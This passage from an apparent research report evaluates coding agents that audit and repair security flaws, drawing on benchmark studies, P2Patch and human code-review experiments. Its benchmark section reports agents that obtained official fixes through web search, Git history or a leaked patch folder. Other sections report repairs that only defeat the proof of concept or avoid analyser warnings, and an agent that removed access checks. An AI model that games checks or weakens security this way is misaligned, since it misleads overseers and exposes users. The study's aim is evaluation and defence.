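| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 of 10 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two-thirds of its own failing drafts, so a second review by the same model can be worthwhile. Opus 4.7 fixed somewhat more of GPT-5.5's failing drafts, but it was also better at programming. GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Opus 4.7's failing drafts than Opus 4.7 did, and it broke many more working programs. If Opus 4.7 were especially bad at finding its own mistakes, GPT-5.5 should have fixed more of those drafts than Opus 4.7 did, but ten drafts are too few to rule out that possibility.

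Song reused the 150 planted errors from *Cross-Context Review* and held the number of reviews constant. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had produced the original work, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, a statistically significant improvement. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better as a reviewer than Opus 4.6.

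Two Opus 4.6 reviews shared 52% of the errors that either found, compared with 37–46% for Opus 4.6 and a different model, so changing the model made the reviews only somewhat less alike. On the code modules, which matter most here, Opus 4.6 scored higher than the other models. The experiment provides little evidence about whether models overlook their own mistakes, because the errors were planted in Opus 4.6's work and were not ones it had made on its own.

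Buying the second model from another company may help, but it does not guarantee that the two models' errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when from different developers. These results come largely from multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to tell whether two models gave the same wrong answer. Ghanem adds that companies train their models on much of the same public code.

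He recommends adding checks that do not depend on a language model's judgement, such as static analysers, sanitizers and proofs. These can restore independence for the types of flaw they cover. A sanitizer will detect an illegal memory access even if the code looks normal to both agents, but it will not detect a missing ownership check.

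## Whether the developer agent's fix removes the vulnerability

A correct finding protects nobody until the developer agent turns it into a working repair. Suppose the shop's auditor correctly reports that any logged-in customer can open another customer's invoice. The developer agent can still get the repair wrong in three ways:

- It blocks one route and leaves the cause. The invoice page now checks ownership, but a second address that serves the same invoice as a PDF does not.
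- It breaks something the shop needs. The page now refuses everyone except the customer who placed the order, including the support staff who answer questions about bills.
- It adds another flaw. To look up the owner, the new code pastes the invoice number straight into a database command, so an attacker can insert commands of their own.

A script that repeats the original attack would fail against all three versions, so a pipeline that checked nothing else would merge any of them.

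Security patches were sometimes defective long before coding agents existed. *SoK* (2025), a review of automated vulnerability repair, cites an earlier finding that about 12% of security patches are defective: 7% do not fully fix the flaw and 5% introduce a new one.

Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues describe an incomplete repair by human maintainers in *P2Patch* (2026). The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives into a folder, and an archive could contain a file whose name led out of that folder. In 2016 the maintainers added a check that the file's full path begins with the folder's path. The check compares characters, though, and a neighbouring folder can begin with the same ones:

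```
/tmp/x/target          the permitted folder
/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f   a file outside it that passes the check
```

The maintainers understood the flaw and put the check in the right place, and it stopped the reported attack. But it left a gap, which they closed more than nine years later by adding a slash to the end of the folder path used in the comparison.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined flaws in which a language model's output reaches sensitive code. Developer agents trying to fix these flaws often kept the application working but left it open to attack, or stopped the attack by breaking a feature.

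### Stopping the crash and passing the maintainers' tests

How often a repair counts as successful depends on the test it has to pass. *The History Is the Detector* describes a pipeline that produced repairs for 23 findings, and all 23 repairs stopped the proof of concept from working. Its researchers say this does not measure general correctness. Only 11 of the findings came from an independent codebase, and the researchers relied on the agent's own record of the results. According to *PatchBench* (2026), four earlier benchmarks also replayed a single proof of concept to judge whether a flaw was gone.

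At Northwestern University, Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how much a stricter test changes the result. They collected 112 historical bugs from 84 open-source projects, of which 25 were in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. The agent received a description of each bug, much as a developer agent receives a finding. Its repair then went through four checks:

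1. The project still builds.
2. The proof of concept no longer triggers the flaw in any of ten runs.
3. The project's existing tests still pass.
4. The tests that the maintainers added with their own repair also pass.

The fourth check covers inputs close to the bug and the behaviour the maintainers wanted to keep. The researchers ran three generations of Claude in the same harness:

| Model | Stopped the proof of concept | Passed the existing tests | Passed the maintainers' added tests |
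|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7's repairs stopped the proof of concept from working for 101 of the 112 bugs, but 33 of those 101 repairs failed the tests the maintainers added. Nearly every repair passed the existing tests, so those tests detected almost none of these failures.

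A bug in PHP's range() function, which returns a list of values between two endpoints, shows what the added tests can detect. The function checked whether both endpoints were text by adding the numbers PHP assigns to their types, but some pairs of different types had a total as high as two pieces of text. The number and empty list in range(9.9, []) were one such pair, so PHP tried to read a non-text value as text and crashed.

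Le and colleagues compare two repairs. The maintainers' repair replaces the sum with a direct check for mixed types. A more defensive repair keeps the sum and raises an error just before the dangerous read unless both endpoints are text. Both stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But the defensive repair fails a test the maintainers added, because it rejects range(9.9, '0'). PHP is supposed to accept that call, convert the text "0" to a number and return a list of numbers.

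The defensive repair removes the crash, so the 61% is not the share of vulnerabilities that Opus 4.7 removed. The 33 failures may include repairs that left the flaw reachable, repairs that broke a feature, and acceptable repairs that differ from what the maintainers wanted. Le and colleagues do not give a count for each. The earlier example of the value of human review assumed that 90% of repairs work, which is about the highest the share could be for Opus 4.7 on these bugs.

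The sample favours well-maintained projects whose bugs are easy to reproduce, and some of the fixes may have been in the models' training data. Anthropic has also released newer models since Opus 4.7.

### How the test setup changes the score

Le and colleagues also found that the details of a benchmark can change its scores more than a new model does. Some of these details let the agent find the answer. In one trial, an agent with web access searched online for the bug it was supposed to repair, downloaded the official fix and followed it. In another, an agent searched the project's Git history and found an earlier change that used the same solution. In a third, the harness had left the official patch in a folder the agent could read, and the agent's edits matched it exactly.

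These agents may not have set out to cheat, since a programmer repairing a bug that had come back would also look up how colleagues fixed it the first time. But their scores don't show whether they could repair a vulnerability that nobody has fixed before, which is what the shop needs. The researchers removed the Git history for their main experiments. The five benchmarks in their survey that other researchers use with agents each had at least one of the problems on their list.

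Missing information can make an agent look worse than it is. Sonnet 4.0 stopped the proof of concept for 92% of the C and C++ bugs when the prompt included instructions for building and testing the project, but for only 72% when it didn't. C and C++ projects use many different build systems, and an agent that can't build the program can't test its fix. Go and Rust projects mostly use standard commands, and the instructions made little difference there. With the instructions, fixes for only two more of the 25 C and C++ bugs passed the tests the maintainers had added.

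A correct repair can also count as a failure. One agent fixed a flaw in the web framework Fiber, then improved a test in a file that the maintainers' new test also changes. The edits clashed, so the grading program could not install the maintainers' test and recorded a failure. Such clashes appeared in about 32% of cases in one complete run. The researchers now restore the original test files before grading.

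In another experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.0 the proof of concept for each of the 62 Go bugs as a short, readable program. The number of repairs that stopped the proof of concept rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the maintainers' added tests rose only from 26 to 30. The proof of concept gave the agent a clear target, and many of the additional repairs did little more than stop it. Cloudflare's pipeline could have the same problem, because it sends a working test with each confirmed finding.

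### Attacking the repaired program

A pipeline can avoid relying on one proof of concept by having another agent attack each repair. Iranmanesh and colleagues built a system called P2Patch that does this. One agent turns the finding into a working exploit, and a second edits the program until the exploit fails. The first agent then tries to exploit the same vulnerability in the repaired program in a different way. If it succeeds, the second agent has to block that exploit too. At the end, the system reruns all the exploits.

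Ordinary code decides whether an exploit worked, so neither agent grades its own work. The system treats a timeout or a failed build as inconclusive, because otherwise a repair that stopped the program from starting would appear to have blocked every attack.

The researchers tested P2Patch on 101 published vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a new exploit after the repair had blocked the first. The agent had a limited budget, so it may have missed gaps in some of the other repairs.

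To score the final repairs, the researchers used separate exploits that the agents had never seen:

| | Claude Code, one repair | P2Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that the official fix blocks | 78.1% blocked | 84.7% blocked |
| Exploits that still work after the official fix | 42.1% blocked | 62.5% blocked |

P2Patch therefore improved the repairs, but about 15% of the exploits in the first row still worked. The second row shows that an agent can sometimes repair more than the maintainers did. The maintainers later closed 14 of the gaps in that row themselves.

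The shop could use the same method on its invoice page. After the first repair, an attacking agent looking for other ways to open the invoice might well find the PDF address.

### Repairs that start from a wrong diagnosis

In the cases so far, the developer agent knew what was wrong. But when auditors missed a flaw in a single change, they most often reported a different problem in the right file, so a developer agent will regularly receive reports like this. It may then add a harmless but useless check, as in the shop example, where the check requires the invoice number to consist of digits. The larger danger is that the pipeline marks the finding as fixed and nobody looks at that code again.

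Researchers have measured the effect of a wrong location more often than the effect of a wrong cause. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) gave three models the same vulnerabilities with different hints. The models repaired an average of 54.3 when given the exact line, 46.3 when given no line number, and slightly fewer, 42.7, when given an imprecise line. *Agent That Debugs* (2025) likewise found that its system produced fewer correct repairs when the system had misjudged the root cause or the place to fix.

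Tests on old public bugs may understate how often a developer agent's fixes fail. In *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands* (2025), researchers pointed GPT-3.5 to a line that contained only a curly bracket, four lines above the flaw. The model still produced the developers' own fix, and the researchers ask how it could have done so unless it had memorised the fix. A developer agent working on private code has no published fix to remember.

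A correct diagnosis can make a repair much more likely to succeed. GPT-5.2 repaired about 90% of the EVMbench flaws when told which mechanism was broken. Requiring a proof of concept before the repair can also guard against a wrong diagnosis. If the auditor wrongly reports that the invoice page accepts database commands, the validator will fail to insert one, and the developer agent won't start on the wrong repair. The validator must then send the finding back for another look, because rejecting it would leave the real flaw in place.

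### Ten programs written, audited and repaired by agents

Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, followed a pipeline from writing code to repairing it. Claude Code, running mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote new C versions of ten standard Linux programs, including the text search tool grep, the build tool make and the file transfer program tnftp. The agents worked from the published manuals and could not run the original programs or read their source code.

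Agents turned the manual into a list of features and tests, designed the program and wrote it. An agent with a clean context then checked the program against the manual. Another agent, also with a clean context, audited the code for security flaws using sanitizers, static analysers and debuggers, and sent its findings to the developer agent. After each repair, an agent checked the program against the manual again before the next security audit. The cycle ended when the auditor reported no flaws of high or medium severity, or after 20 audits.

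The auditors were not allowed to use fuzzing, because the researchers were saving it for the final measurement. They fuzzed the new programs and the latest human-written versions with 4,280 random inputs and with AFL++, a tool that uses each run to choose better inputs. They then traced every failure to its cause:

| | Human-written versions | Agent-written versions |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct crashes | 15 | 2 |
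| Distinct hangs | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 5 |

Three of the five failures in the agents' programs came from existing libraries that the human-written versions also used:

| Program | Failure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| grep | A search pattern with several plus signs in a row uses up the memory | Shared pattern-matching library |
| ptx | A complex search pattern crashes the program | The same library |
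| tnftp | An unmatched quotation mark crashes the program | Shared command-line library |
| dc | The program tries to calculate a number with hundreds of thousands of digits | Its own code (the human-written version does the same) |
| ptx | A 2.6 MB file without line breaks takes more than ten minutes | An inefficient algorithm in its own code |

These are good results for the agents, but they do not show how much the security audit contributed, because the researchers never fuzzed a version from before the audit. The developer agent also followed secure coding rules and ran tests throughout, and a person settled questions that the manual left open. Any of these could explain part of the difference. The agents' versions also avoided some crashes by accepting fewer kinds of input. For example, their tnftp discards accented letters and other non-ASCII characters typed at its prompt, so it avoids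 a faulty part of the command-line library.

According to the researchers' notes, the audits found real defects. In the text viewer less, the auditors found reads past the end of a memory area and more than 200 uses of memory that the program had never initialized. In the command shell dash, they found an input that caused an endless loop, and the developer agent fixed the bug. In tnftp, they found that a malicious server could send hidden control commands to the user's terminal.

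The notes also show why one round was not enough. In `less`, the developer agent repaired a path on which the program failed to close a file. The next audit found three more paths with the same defect, and a later audit found one more. An auditor that finds one missing ownership check should therefore look for the same flaw in similar pages. Some repairs broke working features. It took 14 security audits of `make` before the auditor stopped reporting serious flaws.

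Auditors also sent the developer agent false findings. In grep, one auditor claimed the program should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, although the manual says a negative limit means no limit. The developer agent made the change, but the next auditor reread the manual and had the change reversed.

An accepted program could still be badly incomplete. The agents' version of make had passed all its own tests and more than 20 checks against the manual, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they tried to build the Linux kernel and 17 other pieces of software with it. The repairs took about another week. The final fuzzing can also miss flaws like the shop's, because they cause no crash.

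### One analyst or seven, over several rounds

*Communicative Agents for Code Security* (Brnák, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Brno University of Technology, makes the kind of comparison that the Linux study lacks. Brnák had two open models write short Python programs from two sets of prompts that invite security flaws. Each model wrote the programs alone, with one security analyst agent, and with seven analyst agents that each looked for one category of flaw. In the last setup, another agent combined the analysts' reports, and the coding agent revised its program for up to three rounds.

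Three static analysers (Bandit, CodeQL and Semgrep) checked the results, and a program counted as vulnerable if any of them reported a flaw:

| Model and prompts | No analyst | One analyst | Seven analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 29 prompts | 94.3% | 67.8% | 70.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 29 prompts | 85.9% | 80.2% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 121 prompts | 63% | 42% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 121 prompts | 57% | 39% | 32% |

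Adding an analyst lowered the share of vulnerable programs every time. With Qwen, seven analysts did much better than one on the smaller set and somewhat better on the larger one, but with Llama they did no better than one. On some prompts, the revised program had flaws that the model's unaided version did not. Both models are old and far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of how today's agents would perform.

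Another problem with the comparison is that Brnák checked that each program was valid Python, but not that it did what the prompt asked. A coding agent could therefore improve its score by deleting the risky part of the program. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving model-written code, reports that techniques for making code secure often delete vulnerable lines.

Brnák set the limit of three rounds after informal trials in which some runs never ended, because the coding agent kept fixing one problem and introducing another. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) found that the number of vulnerabilities rose substantially in later rounds of revision by a model. It recommends at most three consecutive rounds without human review.

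A larger study suggests that repairs can do such damage, but that it is easy to overcount. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) analysed 5,968 sequences in which a model repaired files that configure servers and networks, with up to five rounds per sequence. They counted a regression whenever a security check that had passed failed after a repair. Some repairs did weaken security, but most of the apparent regressions came from how the checks count files that describe several resources. For repairs of this kind, *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that security got worse in 3.3% of scenarios on a strict count and 13.8% on an inclusive one.

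Another round of repair seems more likely to help when the finding is precise. *Detect–Repair–Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found the clearest gains when the guidance was specific and the repair stayed within one file. When the guidance was vague or the changes spanned several files, later rounds often had to address side effects of earlier ones.

### Static analysers as graders

Many studies of repair, including Brnák's, rely on static analysers to decide whether the final code is secure. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, tested how far such verdicts can be trusted. Their reviewers examined 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, each from a task designed to invite one particular flaw, and found that flaw in 39% of them. They then compared two analysers with the reviewers' labels:

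| | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 34% | 54% |
| Precision | 67% | 52% |
| Verdicts that match the reviewers' | 61% | 65% |
| Programs declared secure (reviewers: 61%) | 80% | 60% |

Semgrep missed close to half of the vulnerable programs and flagged many secure ones. Its estimate of the overall share of secure programs is still almost correct, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. These errors would go undetected in a study that reported only that share.

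An analyser's grades are less reliable when it also guided the repairs, because the developer agent may learn to avoid its warnings without removing the flaw. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that FDSP, a repair method guided by Bandit, improved GPT-4's code by 32.7 percentage points when Bandit graded the results, but by 10.2 points when CodeQL did. Brnák's experiment avoids this particular problem because language models guided the repairs and the analysers only graded them.

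An analyser can also let a harmful repair through. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that the share of cases with hidden security damage rose from 12.5% to 20.8% in an experiment that used Semgrep to decide which changes to accept, because a deleted protection does not match any of Semgrep's rules.

### When reviewers give conflicting instructions

A developer agent may delete a protection because another reviewer objected to it. *Too Many Cooks*, by the software security company Contrast Security, describes one such case. The company's engineers asked an agent to write a function that lets administrators delete database records. The first version did not check who was calling it. Several reviewing agents pointed this out, and the developer agent added a login requirement and a check that the user was an administrator.

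Another reviewer checked that the code did only what the specification asked for. The specification did not mention a login, so this reviewer reported the new checks as a serious problem. The developer agent received all the complaints in one list, with no order of priority, and removed the checks, so anyone on the network could then delete records.

This is one incident from a company that sells security products, and it does not show how often such conflicts occur. But the mechanism is plausible. Security reviewers usually ask for more code, while a reviewer who enforces the specification asks for less, and deleting the disputed lines is an easy way to resolve the disagreement.

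Contrast Security recommends that no other reviewer be able to get a security control removed, and that a person decide when the reviewers still disagree after two or three rounds. It also recommends reviewing the specification before an agent writes any code. In its own small trial, reviewing agents found the flaws planted in four specifications and a real weakness in one that the engineers had considered secure.

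The shop's specification would need to state the ownership rule and an exception for support staff. If the team turned both into tests that the developer agent cannot edit, a fix that locked out support staff would fail the tests. So would a later change that removed the ownership check, no matter which reviewer had asked for it.

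## Whether human reviewers find what the agents miss

A human reviewer in an auditor-developer pipeline may check the auditor's findings and discard the false ones, or may read the code and look for vulnerabilities independently. A reviewer who only checks findings has no reason to open code in which the auditor reported nothing.

The shop's auditor found 15 of the 20 known vulnerabilities and filed ten findings that matched none of them. If all ten are false, the two jobs change different numbers:

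| What people do | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 60% |
| Check every finding and make no mistakes | 75% | 100% |
| Check every finding and wrongly reject one real flaw | 70% | 100% |
| Read the code and find two of the five missed flaws | 85% | 63% |

When the auditor reports the wrong cause in the right file, as in most misses on SecPRBench, a careful human reviewer may notice the real cause while trying to confirm the report. Misses at Airbnb were usually empty reports, which give the reviewer no finding to check.

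### People who check findings

GitHub's Security Lab has people check everything its agents report. Peter Stöckli, a GitHub researcher, says in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* that a team member confirms each bug and then decides whether it is serious enough to report. Each report includes a proof of concept. The researchers usually send it from their own accounts, answer the maintainers' questions, and help write and test the fix.

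Stöckli believes this care contributes to the lab's 95% fix rate. Maintainers therefore seem to find the reports worth acting on, but the rate covers only flaws that the lab reported, so it does not measure how many the agents missed. The researchers can also help the agents find more flaws. Stöckli says they sometimes add information from other sources to the threat model before the search begins, which could supply a rule that is not in the code.

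OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits organised similar checks for Patch the Planet, a programme that looks for and repairs vulnerabilities in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week its engineers used models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber on 19 projects, including curl and Python, and found hundreds of bugs. They publicly filed 51 issues and 64 pull requests, and the projects had already merged 37 of the pull requests. Some of the pull requests added tests or features rather than repairing vulnerabilities.

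According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits engineers reviewed every security issue by hand before submitting it. They reproduced the evidence, compared the finding with the project's documentation and threat model, removed duplicates and reassessed the severity. OpenAI says the review was necessary because its models produce many false positives. Neither organisation says how many findings the engineers rejected, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the review improved precision. Both have a commercial interest in the programme's success.

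The engineers can put some of what they know into the auditor's instructions. Trail of Bits found that models rate every finding as critical unless they have guidance on severity, and that one cryptography project's security documentation greatly reduced false positives. Such documents save people time, but a person still has to write them and keep them correct.

The programme may also include engineers reading the code independently of the models. On its application page, Trail of Bits offers maintainers an engineer who spends a full week "finding and triaging bugs" in their code. Counting the flaws that these engineers found and the models missed would show directly what people add, but the two accounts of the first week do not separate the engineers' discoveries from the models'.

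VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, says Anthropic's Mythos model reported five findings in curl, and checking confirmed only one as a real vulnerability. Three were false positives, and one was a bug with no security consequences. VulnCheck uses this case to question Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings in a much larger project were real. It also says Anthropic's public list has more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. But a duplicate can describe a real flaw, and five findings from one project are too few to estimate how often the model's findings are real.

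Checking the agents' findings also takes time that people could spend reading code. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), an open-source maintainer describes receiving 20 to 40 security reports a week, almost all written by AI. At half an hour each, they would take 10 to 20 hours. Tech Trenches' *AI Finds the Holes* gives a first-hand account of a company where an agent reviews ordinary changes and the writer checks its findings by hand. Most of the findings are false. His team still reviews the code, so the agent has added to the team's work.

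### How many vulnerabilities people find by reading

Two online experiments measured how often programmers notice a vulnerability in a code change. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Most were working programmers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers did not mention security at first.

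Each participant received one of two versions. In one, the code pasted an employee's ID straight into a database command. This flaw, SQL injection, appears in textbooks. In the other version, the code accepted a quantity without checking its limits, and a user could gain something by entering a negative number. After the first review, the researchers told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again:

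| | SQL injection | Missing limit on a quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

The quantity flaw is closer to the shop's missing ownership check, since in both cases the code looks normal unless the reader thinks of how someone could abuse it. Two-thirds of the reviewers missed the quantity flaw even when they knew something was wrong and had everything they needed on the screen.

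Many participants said they had been looking for other kinds of problems. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether asking people to look for security flaws would help. In the study, 150 people reviewed a 160-line code change for registering users on a website. The change contained two vulnerabilities: an error message that wrote sensitive account data to a log, and the use of MD5, an outdated method of scrambling passwords that attackers can break.

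The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. One received no special instructions. Another was asked to look for security problems and given a definition of a vulnerability. The other two got the same request and a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 questions, and the other's had seven chosen for this change. Both checklists covered the two planted flaws.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw | Average recall |
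|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) | 12% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) | 54% |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) | 51% |
| The same, with seven questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) | 57% |

The last column scores each reviewer as an auditor, by the share of the two flaws they found. Asking reviewers to look for security problems raised this share from an average of 12% to 54%, and adding checklists made no further significant difference. Braz and colleagues describe reviewers with security instructions as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of reviewers who found the MD5 flaw roughly tripled.

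A team that requires a person to approve each change may therefore get very different results depending on what it asks that person to do. Security is a small part of ordinary reviewing. Braz and colleagues cite an earlier study of the Chromium browser in which only about 1% of review comments concerned potential security flaws. They also cite an experiment in which people who manually reviewed web applications for security were not very effective.

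These figures are not comparable with the agents' recall on SecPRBench, because the people reviewed short, self-contained changes with planted flaws, while the agents reviewed real changes to some of the world's largest codebases. The experiments with people tested only four vulnerabilities. Most people who opened either study did not finish it, so those who did may have been unusually interested in code review.

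The experiments also leave out the main advantage SRLabs claims for human reviewers, knowing what the organisation intended. In both studies, the researchers wrote new code so that no participant would already know it. An engineer at the shop might remember that customers must never see each other's invoices and spot the missing check at once. But she might also be reviewing her sixth change of the day, while each participant had only one to read.

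### Flaws that reviewers caught and missed in Chromium OS

Records of real reviews avoid some of these problems. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), Paul, Turzo and Bosu studied Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, where several colleagues must approve each change. They searched about 405,000 reviews for comments containing security-related words, read the likely ones, and identified 516 reviews in which someone caught a vulnerability. They then traced known vulnerabilities back to 374 changes that reviewers had approved.

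| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught one | Reviews that missed one |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource, such as memory | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parts that run at the same time (two categories) | 182 | 23 |
| Wrong calculation, such as the size of a buffer | 65 | 17 |
| Missing or faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Missing or faulty validation of input | 9 | 72 |
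| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |

The two groups cannot be combined into a recall figure for the reviewers (516 of 890, or 58%), because the researchers collected them by different methods and neither is complete. The search for comments would overlook a reviewer who caught a flaw but used none of the chosen words, and the list of missed flaws includes only those that somebody later discovered.

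The differences between types are more informative, because some are far too large to be chance. Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tended to catch flaws they could recognise from a few lines and miss those that required running the code or understanding more of the program. The search words may exaggerate the contrast, because they include "race", "deadlock" and "leak", which reviewers naturally use for coordination and memory problems. A reviewer who asks "shouldn't we check the owner here?" uses no obvious security word.

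Agents have trouble with many of the same flaws as human reviewers, including missing checks and code that uses memory after freeing it. In Chromium OS, reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when a change touched more directories, and the agents' recall on SecPRBench also fell when a flaw involved more files.

Human reviewers may be better than agents at finding concurrency flaws, which arise between parts of a program that run at the same time. Chromium OS reviewers caught many of them, while the agents tested on SecPRBench found on average fewer than half of its ten. Agents could be better at finding access control flaws. Stöckli told Help Net Security that models are especially good at noticing when one address lacks a check that similar addresses have, which is how the shop's auditor found the flaw in the invoice page.

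Choosing a more experienced reviewer may not be enough to catch vulnerabilities. In Chromium OS, people who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a vulnerability, possibly because they received harder changes or had more to read. But in the 2021 experiment, where everyone reviewed similar code, people who reviewed more often were more likely to find the flaw.

### Why recall on fresh code overstates what a person adds

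If people and agents struggle with the same flaws, a reviewer who works after an auditor will find a smaller share of what remains than of what was there at the start. In the earlier example of 60 easy and 40 hard vulnerabilities, one auditor misses six easy and 36 hard ones. Suppose a human reviewer finds 80% of easy flaws and 10% of hard ones:

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the vulnerabilities in the code | 60 | 40 | 100 |
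| Number the reviewer would find if no agent had audited it | 48 | 4 | 52 |
| Number left by the auditor | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| Number the reviewer finds among those | 4.8 | 3.6 | 8.4 |

The reviewer finds 52% of the flaws in fresh code but only 20% of those the auditor missed. If the flaws the auditor missed were no harder for people to find than the others, the reviewer would find 52% of them too, or about 22 of the 42. A team deciding whether to keep human review needs to know which case is closer to its own, but neither the experiments nor the Chromium OS records show this. In the experiments, no auditor checked the code before the human reviewers did, and the records end in 2019, before coding agents existed.

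### What tests on merged vulnerabilities leave out

The tests of agents cannot fill this gap either. SecPRBench contains only changes that the projects had merged, so whoever reviewed them before the merge either missed the flaw or let it through. Those reviewers' recall on this set is zero because of how Yang and colleagues selected the cases, so an agent's higher recall does not show that it is the better reviewer.

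An agent might also miss some of the flaws that people stopped before the merge, which are absent from the set. Suppose programmers submit 100 vulnerable changes. Human reviewers stop 60, and the other 40 are merged and later become a benchmark. Two different agents could then get the same score:

| | Stopped by people | Merged (the benchmark) | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable changes | 60 | 40 | 100 |
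| Found by agent A | 57 | 30 | 87 |
| Found by agent B | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Both agents find 75% of the vulnerabilities in the benchmark. If the team uses either one alongside its human reviewers, 10 vulnerabilities escape. If it replaces the reviewers, 13 escape with agent A and 40 with agent B. The benchmark can therefore help a team judge how much an agent would add to human review, but not how many more vulnerabilities would escape without the reviewers.

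The same applies to Airbnb's cases, which were flaws already in the company's code, and to reports of agents' successes. OpenAI reports that its researchers found five exploitable vulnerabilities in V8, three of them within days of their introduction. These flaws had got past the project's own checks, so the researchers and their models clearly added to those checks. But the five cases give no information about the flaws that V8's reviewers had already stopped.

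Somebody eventually found and reported each of the 23 SecPRBench flaws that all eight models missed, so flaws that agents miss can still be found later. But those discoveries may have taken months of use, a fuzzer or a specialist's full attention, which makes them poor evidence that a colleague reading the change for half an hour would have found the flaws.

The 516 Chromium OS reviews that caught a vulnerability could supply much of the missing evidence. The project's public review system records the successive versions of a change, so researchers could give an auditor the version that the human reviewer saw, without the comments, and count how many of the flaws it finds. If it missed many of them, teams would still need people for some of the flaws that human reviewers already catch. The researchers would have to allow for the chance that reviews this old are in the models' training data,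 and for the types of flaw that the original word search favoured.

### How an auditor's report could change what people find

People who review code after an agent usually know what the agent reported. The report could point them to suspicious code, or it could make them search less. The two experiments by Braz and colleagues did not give anyone an AI report, so they did not measure its effect on recall, though they contain some indirect evidence about how reviewers might react. The accounts from GitHub, OpenAI and Trail of Bits do not measure the effect either.

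An empty audit report may lead a reviewer to assume that someone else has already taken care of security. In the 2022 study, three participants who had no security instructions said that finding the flaw in the password code was not their responsibility. One wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." In the shop's pipeline, a separate assessment would have taken place, and its report on the invoice page might have been empty, so a reviewer who thinks this way would have even less reason to look for a missing ownership check.

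In the 2021 experiment, the code contained an ordinary programming error as well as the quantity flaw. In eight of the explanations for missing the flaw, people said they had mistaken this error for the vulnerability. An auditor that confidently reports a plausible but harmless problem might likewise lead reviewers to stop searching too early.

A finding can also make people look harder. The warning in the 2021 experiment led 20 of the 80 people who had missed the flaw to find it, although it gave neither the type nor the location. But that warning was always true. A reviewer who has checked dozens of false findings may give the next one less attention, and will have less time for code the auditor did not flag.

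To limit these effects, the reviewer can read a sensitive change and write down her own findings before opening the auditor's report. This keeps her search independent and lets the team compare the two lists to see what she and the auditor each missed, but she may spend time on flaws the auditor has already explained. If she reads the report first, she can concentrate on the rest of the code, provided she still reads it.

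An experiment could test whether reviewers do better when they see the auditor's report before or after reading the code. Researchers would run an auditor on vulnerable and safe code changes, then randomly assign reviewers to see its report before reading the changes, after reading them or not at all. They would count how many of the vulnerabilities the auditor missed were found by each group, separating cases where the auditor reported nothing from those where it gave a wrong diagnosis. All reviewers should receive the same instruction to look for security flaws, because that instruction raised average recall by about 40 percentage points in the 2022 experiment.

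## How much a given recall lowers the risk

The shop's team cannot work out from recall alone how many vulnerabilities will reach its customers. It also needs to know how many changes it merges, how many of them are vulnerable, and how often the repairs hold:

escaped vulnerabilities = N × v × (1 − r × f)

Here N is the number of changes, v is the share that are vulnerable, r is the auditor's recall, and f is the share of correctly reported vulnerabilities that the developer agent removes. The formula counts one vulnerability per vulnerable change and doesn't account for vulnerabilities a human reviewer might catch.

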